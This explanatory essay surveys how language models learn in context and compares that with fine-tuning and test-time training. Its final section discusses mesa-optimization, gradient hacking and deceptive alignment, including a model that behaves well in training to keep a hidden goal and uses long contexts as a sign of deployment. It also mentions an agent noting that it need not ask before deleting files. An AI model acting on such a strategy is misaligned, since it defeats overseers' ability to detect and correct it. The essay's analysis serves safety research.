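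The basic theorem doesn't require any such resemblance. It holds for every prompt and every setting of the weights, including the random weights of a model before training, and it still holds when another kind of layer replaces attention. Because it also holds for models that learn nothing from their examples, it can't by itself explain why trained models improve when they see examples.

### Recognizing a task

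Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of text, including translations, quizzes, reviews and tables of numbers. A set of examples may simply help the model identify which kind it has been given. Xie and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2021. As Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) summarize it in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, the model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept, or task, that it learned in pretraining.

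In the simplest version, the probability of an answer y to a question x after a context C is

p(y | x, C) = Σₜ p(t | C) · p(y | x, t),

where t runs over the tasks the model knows. The examples change only p(t | C), the model's estimate of which task it faces.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both doubling and powers of two, since 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. For x = 3, doubling gives 6 and the power of two gives 8. If doubling was nine times as common in the training text and the examples fit both tasks equally well, the model should put 90% of its probability on 6 and 10% on 8. It should put none on 3, the answer one small gradient step would give, because neither task produces it.

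Task inference explains how a few examples can be enough. The model doesn't have to learn to translate into French from three sentences if it only has to identify the task as translation into French. Task inference also explains why, as Ott mentions, the format of the examples often matters more than whether their answers are correct. A list of film reviews with some wrong labels still shows that the task is to label film reviews.

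But larger models do follow flipped labels, so the answers can matter a great deal. One can explain this by assuming that the model has also learned a task with reversed labels and gives it a low prior probability. However, researchers can explain almost any result by inventing a new task. To make a real prediction, they have to say in advance which tasks the model has learned and how probable each one is, or at least how the model's behavior should change as examples accumulate. Arora and colleagues attempted the latter by fitting a Bayesian scaling law.

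Task inference and gradient descent can both describe in-context learning, because Bayes' rule specifies what a model should predict and gradient descent is a procedure for computing predictions. In the models of Akyürek and colleagues, a learned procedure produced the predictions that Bayes' rule prescribes. The two accounts conflict only when someone claims that a particular model takes specific gradient steps or has a specific set of priors.

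### Finding and copying a pattern

Some in-context learning needs neither a loss nor a list of tasks. Suppose an unusual name, "Orla Venning", appears early in a document, and "Orla" appears again much later. The model can predict "Venning" by finding the earlier "Orla" and copying the word that followed it.

Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. The mechanism usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Venning" carries a mark that it came after "Orla". When the model reads "Orla" again, the induction head attends to the token with that mark, "Venning", and raises its probability of coming next. The same mechanism can continue a repeated layout, such as a list in which every question is followed by a one-word answer.

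Exact copying cannot solve the regression example, because 3 has not appeared before. The head could instead copy 4, the answer of the most similar example, and the softmax version above nearly does this, giving 3.9. Akyürek and colleagues compared their trained models with a method that averages the answers of the three nearest examples. This method matched the models much less closely than least squares did, so those models must do more than copy from similar cases.

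Copying may still be part of how models learn in context. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues needs x and y in the same token, but in text a question and its answer are separate tokens. When the researchers trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, it performed as well as one gradient step only after the first layer had learned to bring each pair together. The model presumably took one step rather than two because it needed the first layer for copying. That layer had to use softmax attention for this to work.

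The difference between copying and learning matters in practice for long contexts. A model that only copies, as the agents in Arike and colleagues' study seemed to do with a meaningless sentence, should return to normal when the format changes. A model that has inferred a task or learned a rule may apply it to questions that look quite different.

### Tests on language models

The proofs cover a limited set of cases. The last row of the table is a 2026 result from Yao and colleagues. They proved that two ways of adapting a model to its context, changing its parameters and routing inputs differently, are both equivalent to a form of ridge regression that compares inputs by their similarity.

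| Proof | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | One linear attention layer with chosen weights | Whether training on text leads to such weights |
| *One Step of Gradient Descent* | The best single linear attention layer for linear regression | Softmax, further layers and text |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Transformers with softmax and chosen weights | Whether training on text leads to such weights |
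| Dherin and colleagues | Any layer that accepts a context, followed by an ordinary network | Whether the implicit change amounts to learning |
| Yao and colleagues | Models with squared loss, a linear last step and fixed features | Language models, which use a different loss and features that change with the context |

None of them establishes that a language model trained on text performs gradient descent on the examples in its context. Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that GPT-style models do something close to it. They compared how a model's internal activity changed when it was given examples in context and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model of the same kind.

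One of the original measures has a flaw. It scales the activations to a standard length before subtracting the model's activations without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. On this measure, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two random changes of a certain size would score 0.25, while in-context learning and fine-tuning averaged 0.19.

Deutch and colleagues ran the same test with corrected measures on a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn from examples, so any similarity to fine-tuning must come from something else.

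| Task | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST5) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (CB) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

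For attention outputs, the untrained model's average similarity is about the same as the trained model's, so this measure doesn't support the claim. For attention scores, the trained model's similarity is clearly higher on two tasks, especially SST5, and about the same on the others. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, which is too strong for attention scores. Still, all the similarities are low.

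Deutch and colleagues also note that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in-context learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on what all the later layers do with its output. When a model reads examples, an early layer can only use what the layers before it have computed. The researchers therefore designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately, based on how well that layer's own output predicts the next token. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores.

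This objection applies to the claim that a context imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. It doesn't affect von Oswald and colleagues' construction. There, gradient descent adjusts a tiny linear model represented inside one layer, so no information has to come back from later layers.

Shen and colleagues also object to that construction. They distinguish the claim that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent from the claim that pretraining produces such weights. The small models were trained only on regression problems, while language models learn from text that was not written to teach in-context learning. The constructed weights are also far sparser than real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero.

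Real models' weights could still implement gradient descent in a less tidy form, so Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. Standard gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it changes the weights, so their order doesn't matter. Reordering eight in-context examples changed LLaMA-7B's predictions considerably. Variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on the order, but less than LLaMA-7B's in-context predictions did.

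The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples they had put in its context. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the fine-tuned model and the model with examples in its context than between two orderings of those examples. When the task was to sort news by topic, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. In most of the tests, the model did better with a few examples in its context than after fine-tuning on them. This fits task recognition, because a model that can already sort news by topic only has to identify the task.

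These results are good evidence that in-context learning in a language model differs from ordinary fine-tuning on the examples, but they don't rule out a gradient-like process in some part of the model. Shen and colleagues tested for such a process by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search all the other possibilities. Both critiques used models from 2023 or earlier. Dherin and colleagues tested implicit weight updates only on linear regression, but they cite a follow-up by Goldwaser and colleagues on modern transformer blocks.

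### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Coin flips are a convenient way to test the Bayesian account on real language models because the correct answer is easy to compute. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a biased prior but broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and their errors came mainly from the prior rather than from faulty updating. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

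A forecast can be bad because the forecaster started with a bad prior or because they updated it incorrectly. Suppose a coin lands heads in 4 of 20 flips. A forecaster who initially considered every bias equally likely should now expect heads with probability 5/22, or 23%. Another, whose initial belief was worth ten earlier flips with seven heads, should expect heads with probability 11/30, or 37%. The second forecast is worse because of its prior, since both forecasters followed Bayes' rule correctly. After 2,000 flips with the same proportion of heads, they would almost agree.

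But coin flips can't show that a model uses Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. After each flip, the Bayesian estimate moves a fraction of the way towards the result, and that fraction shrinks as the flips accumulate. This is exactly a gradient step on the squared error with a shrinking step size. A model that only keeps a running average would also pass the test.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a stricter requirement, based on martingales. A Bayesian forecaster can't expect its forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose a forecaster with no initial preference has seen two heads and one tail in three coin flips, and now expects heads with probability 60%. Heads would raise the forecast to 66.7% and tails would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.6 · 66.7% + 0.4 · 50% = 60%,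 the present forecast.

A model could violate this and still look roughly Bayesian in a test like that of Gupta and colleagues. For example, it might forecast heads at 60%, then raise that forecast to 90% after heads or lower it to 50% after tails. Weighted by the model's own 60% forecast, its next forecast would average 74%, which is inconsistent with 60%. Such violations could matter when a model generates a long text and then continues from it, even if the model responds sensibly to outside data.

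The order effects that Shen and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B count against a simple Bayesian model of independent examples as well as against gradient descent. If coin flips are independent, two heads followed by a tail are the same evidence as a tail followed by two heads. Bigelow and colleagues' finding that later examples tend to add less evidence than earlier ones is also a problem for the simple Bayesian model. The Bayesian account can be repaired by assuming a prior in which order matters, as it often does in real text, but such a prior is harder to specify and the account becomes harder to test.

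*BayesBench* (2026) extends the coin-flip test to conversations. In one version, each flip arrives in its own message, followed by only a brief acknowledgment in the model's turn, until the last message asks for a prediction. In another, several flips arrive in each message. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast for the same flips in both versions, so a difference between the model's forecasts would come from the conversation's format. The last message of the one-flip version also states the total numbers of heads and tails, so the model could forecast well there without having kept count during the conversation.

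## Is in-context learning training that happens during deployment?

In-context learning is not training if training means changing a model's weights through an optimization procedure, because a deployed model's weights stay fixed. It is training if the word covers any change in behavior caused by data, but that definition also includes answering a question about a document. Developers and users can't tell from either definition whether a change will last or whether anyone has checked the data behind it.

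Five narrower tests are more useful. The table applies them to in-context learning, fine-tuning, and test-time training on long contexts, which changes some of a model's weights while the model processes an input.

| Test | In-context learning | Fine-tuning | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Stored keys and values, and so the model's activations | The weights, for every later input | Some of the weights, for the current input |
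| Does a procedure reduce an objective? | No, although prediction error often falls | Yes, a loss the developer chose | Yes, usually the prediction error on the input itself |
| How long does the change last? | Until the text leaves the context | Until the developer replaces the weights | Until the software resets the weights |
| How does it generalize? | Flexibly, for many inferences from facts in the context | Often narrowly, unless the data spell out the consequences | It improves prediction but keeps few details |
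| Who chooses the data? | Whoever or whatever fills the context | The developer | Whoever or whatever fills the context |

### Optimization that happened earlier

No optimizer runs while a model reads a prompt. The model could predict each prompt token from the ones before it, but the software doesn't need to compare those predictions with the actual text, and no error signal flows back through the model.

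Prediction error can still fall as the context grows, because pretraining favored weights that make good use of earlier text. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many tasks, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the examples in a prompt. Optimization in the outer loop produced the model's ability to adapt in the inner loop.

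In-context learning reduces a model's error in predicting the context, which may not be the error people care about. After seeing enough reviews with flipped labels, a model predicts the next label better but judges reviews less accurately. For text the model writes itself, there is no correct next token to compare its prediction with.

### What "unsupervised" means here

In machine learning, unsupervised data are data without labels. *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (2025) gives a supervised and an unsupervised form of in-context learning. In the supervised form, the context holds inputs with their answers, and the model estimates the answer f(x) for a new input x:

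p(f(x) | x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x).

In the unsupervised form, the context holds only samples, and the model produces another from the same distribution:

p(x | x₁, …, xₖ).

In-context learning from a prompt with labeled reviews is supervised. In a long chat or an agent's log, it is closer to unsupervised, because nobody has marked which earlier replies were good, and the model produces more text that fits what is already there.

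For deployment, it matters even more that nobody selects the text in a long session. A developer can also fine-tune on unlabeled text, but chooses it, can filter it, and can test the new model before release. The text in a long session comes from users, web pages, tools and the model itself, and nobody repeats the safety tests as it accumulates. "Unsupervised training" therefore describes a long agent session much better than it describes a carefully written system prompt with hand-picked examples.

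For oversight, a context has the advantage that people can read it and delete any harmful passages they find, which they can't do with fine-tuned weights.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

One argument for treating in-context learning and training as the same process is that training data and prompts are both just evidence. The LessWrong post *In context learning* points out that training turns data into weights, and inference turns weights and an input into an output, so one could write both steps as a single function. However, if the two kinds of evidence were interchangeable, a document should have the same effect in the training data as in the prompt.

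Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but were not stated in the same form.

One set consisted of 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, as with "Daphne Barrington" and the film she directed. The model then had to pick the name that matched the description from four options. With the documents in its context, it was almost always right. After plain fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. It kept choosing names that had followed a description during training, regardless of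 the question.

Another set described 110 categories of animals and objects in invented words, such as "grud" for dog. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts in this set, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same answers, but putting the documents in context still did better. Neither method did well when the only fact the documents gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the questions asked for everything that followed from that fact.

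The researchers then had a model read the documents in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Fine-tuning on both the documents and these additions closed the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the one with the documents in its context. A model's weights can therefore store these inferences, but fine-tuning on the documents alone often doesn't produce them.

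The main experiments tested one 2024 model's knowledge of facts. They do not show whether a habit, such as flattering the user, generalizes more broadly when a model learns it from its context than when a developer trains it in. The researchers put only an eighth of the documents from their largest sets in the context, partly because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew.

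*The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for such gaps. Attention can directly relate two sentences in the same training input. If they are in separate inputs, the first can affect how the model processes the second only by changing the weights, and the step size η keeps that change very small.

To measure how strongly a model can relate texts A and B, they use the separation rank. This is the smallest number of products g(A) · h(B) that add up to the model's output. With a rank of 1, the output cannot reflect whether A and B are consistent with each other. For a simplified transformer with L layers and width d, the logarithm of the rank can grow to roughly

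- d · L for two sentences in one input, and
- d · (L − ½ log₃(1/η)) for two sentences in consecutive training steps.

The second figure is an upper limit and ignores contributions too small to matter. The subtracted term is 6.3 at a step size of one in a million, as if the model had lost about six layers, and 4.2 at one in ten thousand. The proof leaves out the softmax and covers a single training step on the first sentence, whereas real training repeats many facts in different forms. The exact number of layers should therefore not be taken literally.

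Which sentences shared an input also mattered in practice. After 200,000 steps of ordinary pretraining on Wikipedia, small models answered fewer than 50 of 20,000 questions correctly. Another 20,000 steps with related sentences grouped in the same input raised this to about 250, still only just over 1%.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context examples. It worked on the task with swapped "yes" and "no" answers, where in-context examples had worked very badly. Fine-tuning can also interfere with in-context learning. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), fine-tuning Google's small Gemini Nano model to memorize certain data reduced its ability to learn from its context. Fine-tuning experiments therefore don't reliably predict what the same text will do in a prompt.

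### Learning a task or recognizing it

If examples only help a model recognize a task it already knows, the model arguably learns nothing from them. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) support this view in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They prove that a model pretrained on a mixture of hidden tasks needs few examples to pick up one of them, and conclude that the examples identify the task more than they teach it. Tong (2026) gives examples a somewhat larger role in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, and theorizes that pretraining lets a model generalize beyond the tasks it has seen and that examples can lead it to complex tasks that it builds from simpler ones.

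Other evidence is hard to explain as recognition of a known task. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested the Pythia models on patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which cannot have been in the pretraining text. Every model with more than 400 million parameters was nearly perfect on one of these tasks. According to *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), pretraining strongly shapes how a model interprets its examples, but models also seem able to infer functions outside any fixed set of pretrained skills.

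de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, started from a formal definition known as probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. A learner has learned a task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases is no more than ε. The definition doesn't say where the learner has to store what it learned, so a model with fixed weights and examples in its context can qualify. De Wynter's version also requires the learner to succeed when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples.

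The experiments used nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, none of which was trained for long reasoning. The table shows the highest average accuracy on some of the tasks. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the cases, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

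| Task | Best average accuracy (%) | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fixed string of letters | 94 | 50 |
| Checking a route through a graph | 89 | 100 |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 100 |
| Checking whether one string reverses another | 61 | 100 |
| Calculating a vending machine's balance | 16 | 5 |

On seven of the nine tasks, the best result came with 50 or 100 examples. Accuracy might have risen further with more, since 100 was the most de Wynter tried. Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples, so the models could work out much of the task from the examples alone. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one.

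In-context learning does get worse on unfamiliar cases, but this doesn't distinguish it from training. When De Wynter trained decision trees and other standard methods on 2,000 examples, they got worse on these cases too, except on the task of counting zeros. De Wynter also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so some of the improvement came from learning the answer format.

Reliance on earlier skills doesn't distinguish in-context learning from training either. Light fine-tuning in Arora and colleagues' toy models mostly changed which known process the model expected, yet few people would deny that those models were trained. Any method that learns from very little data also needs assumptions from elsewhere. As Yao and colleagues note, one cannot estimate separate parameters from a single observation without imposing some structure in advance. A model that continues a random pattern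 still gets that pattern from the context, even though the procedure it uses came from pretraining.

### Why the label is disputed

An agent that has worked for ten hours and has 400,000 tokens in its context may behave differently from the model its developer tested, and the difference can affect every further step. Dherin and colleagues proved that, for each token, some change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context. Nobody approved the text in that context. A developer who would never release a model fine-tuned on 400,000 unreviewed tokens may still let an agent act on them for the rest of the day. This risk is easier to notice when the process is called unsupervised training than when the weights are described as frozen.

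There are also strong reasons not to call in-context learning training. It doesn't change the model for other users, and clearing the context restores exactly the model the developer tested, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires a copy of the old weights. The equivalent weight change generally differs from token to token, so nobody could save a trained model and run it without the context. Calling the process training also encourages people to apply results from fine-tuning, and the celebrity experiment shows that this can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

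Those who object to calling in-context learning "training" are right about the mechanism and about what is left when the session ends. But whatever the process is called, someone who relies on an agent in its tenth hour needs to know how it behaves with the context it has by then, and a test with an empty context doesn't measure that.

### Changing the weights while reading

The objection that the weights are frozen doesn't apply to test-time training, which updates them during deployment. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. To use information from earlier tokens, the model has to store it in its weights.

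The software processes the context in batches of 1,000 tokens. For each batch, it takes one gradient step on the ordinary next-token loss, then processes the next batch with the new weights. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 128 updates. The updates change only the small networks that follow attention in the last quarter of the model's layers. Each of these layers also has a second small network that the updates leave unchanged, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

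Ordinary pretraining does not prepare the weights for such updates, because it minimizes the loss of a model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers therefore ran the updates during training too, measured the loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. In a small trial, updates without this preparation helped only slightly.

With three billion parameters, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a 128,000-token context 2.7 times as fast. A model with the same 8,000-token window but no weight updates fell behind at long lengths. However, some of the advantage over full attention must come from the starting weights rather than from learning at test time, because the advantage is largest early in the text and appears before the first update.

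The result was very different when the model had to find one fact hidden in 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Password found (%) | Number found (%) | Long identifier found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 86 | 64 |
| 8,000-token window, no updates | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8,000-token window, with updates | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The model with updates did no better on facts outside its window than the model without them. The updates presumably keep what helps predict many later tokens, such as a book's subject and style, and lose a code that appears once. Full attention can still look up the exact words, which is a practical reason not to treat a context as another training set.

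The method also trains the model on its own output, updating the weights once the model has written 1,000 tokens, as it would with a user's text. To test this, the researchers gave the model 8,000 tokens of a book and let it write 8,000 more. Measured with another language model, the result was more predictable than text from the full-attention model, and roughly 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. Predictability is a weak test of quality, because repetitive text is predictable too. The models had no post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether a model's refusals would weaken if it trained on its own mistakes.

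Whoever runs the software decides how long the weight changes last. Tandon and colleagues explain that many forms of test-time training reset the model after each prediction, while some work on video and robots has done better without resets. A chatbot that reset its weights after every conversation would lose the changes just as it loses its context. Without resets, each user would gradually end up with a different, untested model, and deleting the chat would not restore the original.

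Terminology doesn't clearly separate in-context learning from training. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses "in-context learning" for any model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which would include updates to the weights. The two also overlap mathematically. Tandon and colleagues note that in a related method that trains each layer separately, computing every gradient at the starting weights turns the update into linear attention.

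### Notes for the next session

Software can also make a change in the model's behavior outlast the context that caused it, without updating the weights. For example, the model can write notes to a file at the end of a task, and the software can add them to the context of the next session.

The notes have to be short. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical task that uses 500,000 tokens of context and produces about 1,000 tokens of notes. Notes from ten such tasks would take up 10,000 tokens, or 1% of a million-token window, leaving almost all of it free for the eleventh task.

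In this arrangement, the model largely chooses its own data. If it wrongly notes that the user doesn't want to be asked before it deletes files, the mistake will affect every later session, even those with otherwise short and harmless contexts. A model can also give a correct note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a saved note where it did not belong, while Claude ignored the same note. This is only one user's experience, but a developer could easily test for the problem by adding irrelevant notes to ordinary tasks. Unlike a weight update, a bad note is easy to correct once someone finds it.

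### Can a long context replace continual learning?

Continual learning means that a model keeps gaining knowledge and skills after its release. In 2025, people publicly disagreed about whether this requires new weights or only a longer context and better notes. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that he did not expect anyone to solve within a few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a more optimistic view in August, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel.

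Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much experience a context could hold. If an agent records its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover about half an hour, ten million almost six hours, and ten billion about eight months. Text takes much less space. A person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks in words for six hours goes through roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year. On that estimate, a million-token window already holds ten days of work in text form.

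The estimate measures how much fits in a context window, which may be more than a model can use. Epoch AI acknowledges that a written record may leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how people have trouble putting into words, and that models can lose coherence long before their windows are full. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, models sometimes strayed from the task and lost large sums with much of the window still unused. Cost also limits window size. Google built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

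*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that long context windows, good retrieval and capable models may do the job of continual learning by different means, just as planes fly without flapping their wings. But the post also warns that in-context learning probably works only with representations the model already has. If so, an agent could learn an office's filing rules from its context but might never acquire a skill that needs new representations. A commenter on the post discusses what Patel calls the perpetual first-day intern, a model that has to relearn how an organization works. The commenter thinks that training on knowledge of the organization would give the model skills as well as facts.

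Experiments so far suggest that learning from context and updating weights each do something the other does badly. Models draw more flexible inferences from facts in their context than from facts learned through plain fine-tuning, and with full attention they can find a single detail among 128,000 tokens. Weight updates use no space in the context window and keep the computation per new token constant, but they lose most details. Tandon and colleagues expect the two to complement each other, with updated weights as long-term memory and attention as short-term memory. An assistant that combined them would be harder to check than one that depends on its context alone, because part of what it learned from a user would no longer exist as text.

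## Does behavior deep in a long context escape the pressure of the training loss?

When a model follows its context, developers can study its behavior by changing that context. It would be harder to study a model that had acquired its own goal and pursued it only in situations that training rarely covered. Positions deep in a long context are an obvious candidate for such situations, because so few training tokens lie there.

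The main argument against this possibility is that pretraining scores every prediction, so training removes any goal that makes predictions worse, because it raises the loss. How well this argument holds for long contexts depends on how much a rare increase in loss affects training, and on whether the goal raises the loss during training at all.

### How training removes a goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues supplied the terms of this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. They call a model produced by gradient descent a mesa-optimizer if it also runs such a search.

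The objective a model learns can match the training objective on all the training data and differ elsewhere. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with a blue door would show which. A very long context could expose the same kind of difference in a language model.

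In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to next-token prediction. If a model has a goal other than predicting well, either pursuing that goal makes some predictions worse, or the model predicts well because doing so serves the goal, for instance by keeping training from changing it. In the first case, the worse predictions raise the loss, so gradient descent will act against the goal.

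*Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) explains why such a goal could not easily protect itself. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once. If one part of the network corrupts the output of another, the update weakens the first part, its inputs, the connection between the two, and the second part's response. The first part cannot accept a higher loss now in exchange for a lower one later, because each update uses only the current gradient. The post describes a failed attempt to build a counterexample by hand, but acknowledges that the failure may only reflect a lack of creativity. The argument also assumes that the model's outputs don't affect its future training data, which is true of ordinary pretraining but not of reinforcement learning.

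The pressure largely disappears if the model predicts well for the sake of another goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B, and training can change that goal only after the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in round one, training corrects its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, its goal stays the same and it reaches B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this does best by behaving perfectly during training. Its real goal then hardly affects its outputs, so the loss puts almost no pressure on that goal. They call this deceptive alignment.

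Deceptive alignment requires a model to have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, understand something of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues judged it less likely to arise in pretraining than in other kinds of training, because predicting the next token is a simple goal with no direct reward for long-term planning, and because a model gains little at first from understanding its own situation. They were less confident about reinforcement learning, which most current agents have undergone, because it might turn the mechanisms a model uses to predict goal-directed people into goals of its own.

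### A small average cost

A goal that does worsen predictions might still survive if it acted only on rare inputs. As an invented example, suppose that 0.1% of training tokens lie deep in long contexts and that the behavior costs 0.5 nats on each of them. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A cost of 0.5 nats means that the model gives the true token only 61% of the probability it would otherwise have given it. The average loss rises by

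0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 nats.

If the average loss is 2 nats, this is an increase of 0.025%, and nobody would notice it on a training curve.

Gradient descent pushes against any behavior that raises the average loss, however slightly. Suppose 0.1% of training tokens are deep in a long context, and a behavior of strength g, from 0 to 1, adds 0.5 · g to the loss on each of them. The slope of the average loss with respect to g is then 0.0005, compared with 0.5 for a behavior that occurs on every token. If g starts at 1 and the step size is 0.01, the rare behavior disappears after 200,000 steps and the common one after 200. The correction is a thousand times slower, but in a run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is still 10 billion tokens that all push in the same direction. Real weights affect many behaviors at once, so the correction would be less regular in practice.

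Developers also concentrate long contexts in part of the training run. In the last phase of DeepSeek-V3's context extension, up to three quarters of the predictions could have had more than 32,000 tokens before them. A behavior that appeared only after 32,000 tokens and added 0.5 nats to the loss on each token would raise the average loss in that phase by up to 0.375 nats, which would be easy to notice. An average over all of pretraining therefore greatly understates the pressure against such behavior.

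The pressure is zero only at lengths that training never reached, such as the upper part of a window that a developer extended only by rescaling positions. It is very weak if the behavior is rare even among tokens deep in the context. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* adds that a harmful circuit could last a whole training run in a region where the loss is extremely flat.

Because training minimizes the average loss, it can also keep a circuit that raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others. Suppose a habit lowers the loss by 0.001 nats on each ordinary token, with these making up 99.9% of all tokens, and raises it by 0.5 nats on each token deep in a long context. The average loss falls by about 0.0005 nats, so training would keep the habit unless the model also learned to switch it off in long contexts. This seems a more realistic way for bad predictions to persist than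 a hidden goal, since the habit improves predictions on short text.

### What carries over from short text

A model uses the same weights at token 100 and at token 100,000. Training on short text would fully penalize a goal that worsened predictions at every length, so to survive, the goal would need a switch that keeps it off in short contexts. Gradient descent doesn't favor such a switch, because the switch doesn't lower the loss. One could arise by accident, or the model could infer from its context that training is over.

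Hubinger and colleagues (2019) list a longer running time and access to more memories among the differences between training and deployment that a deceptive model might detect. If no training sequence exceeded 256,000 tokens, a context of 600,000 would be nearly conclusive evidence of deployment. They also mention opportunities to defect that are too rare to come up in training. Deceptive alignment is therefore the form of the hidden-goal worry in which length matters most, and the one the loss argument does least to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues describe much of their analysis as speculative.

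Good behavior also carries over through the shared weights, though imperfectly. The experiments with randomized positions suggested that a skill learned only in short texts may fail in long ones. The model then makes more mistakes, but they need not serve any purpose.

### A good predictor follows its context

The pressure of the training loss is itself a simpler explanation for most changes in behavior after many examples. Suppose the context contains a hundred rude replies from an assistant, and the next reply is also rude. A model that gave a rude reply a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats, while one that gave it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Pretraining therefore favors the model that shifts toward rudeness, and this shift requires neither an escape from the pressure of the loss nor a hidden goal.

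Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompted model as inferring what state of the world probably produced the text so far, then predicting what that world would produce next. After a hundred rude replies, the most likely source is a rude assistant. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* analyzes a simplified model in which a gate selects between a predictor stored in the weights and one that relies on the context. The paper identifies conditions on the training data under which each kind of predictor emerges.

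Pretraining favored continuing the pattern in the context, while post-training penalized rudeness, probably mostly in much shorter contexts. A deployed model that turns rude after a hundred rude examples may therefore be escaping the pressure of post-training while doing what pretraining favored. It is uncertain whether post-trained models still work as predictors. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, but one that predicts a particular kind of text.

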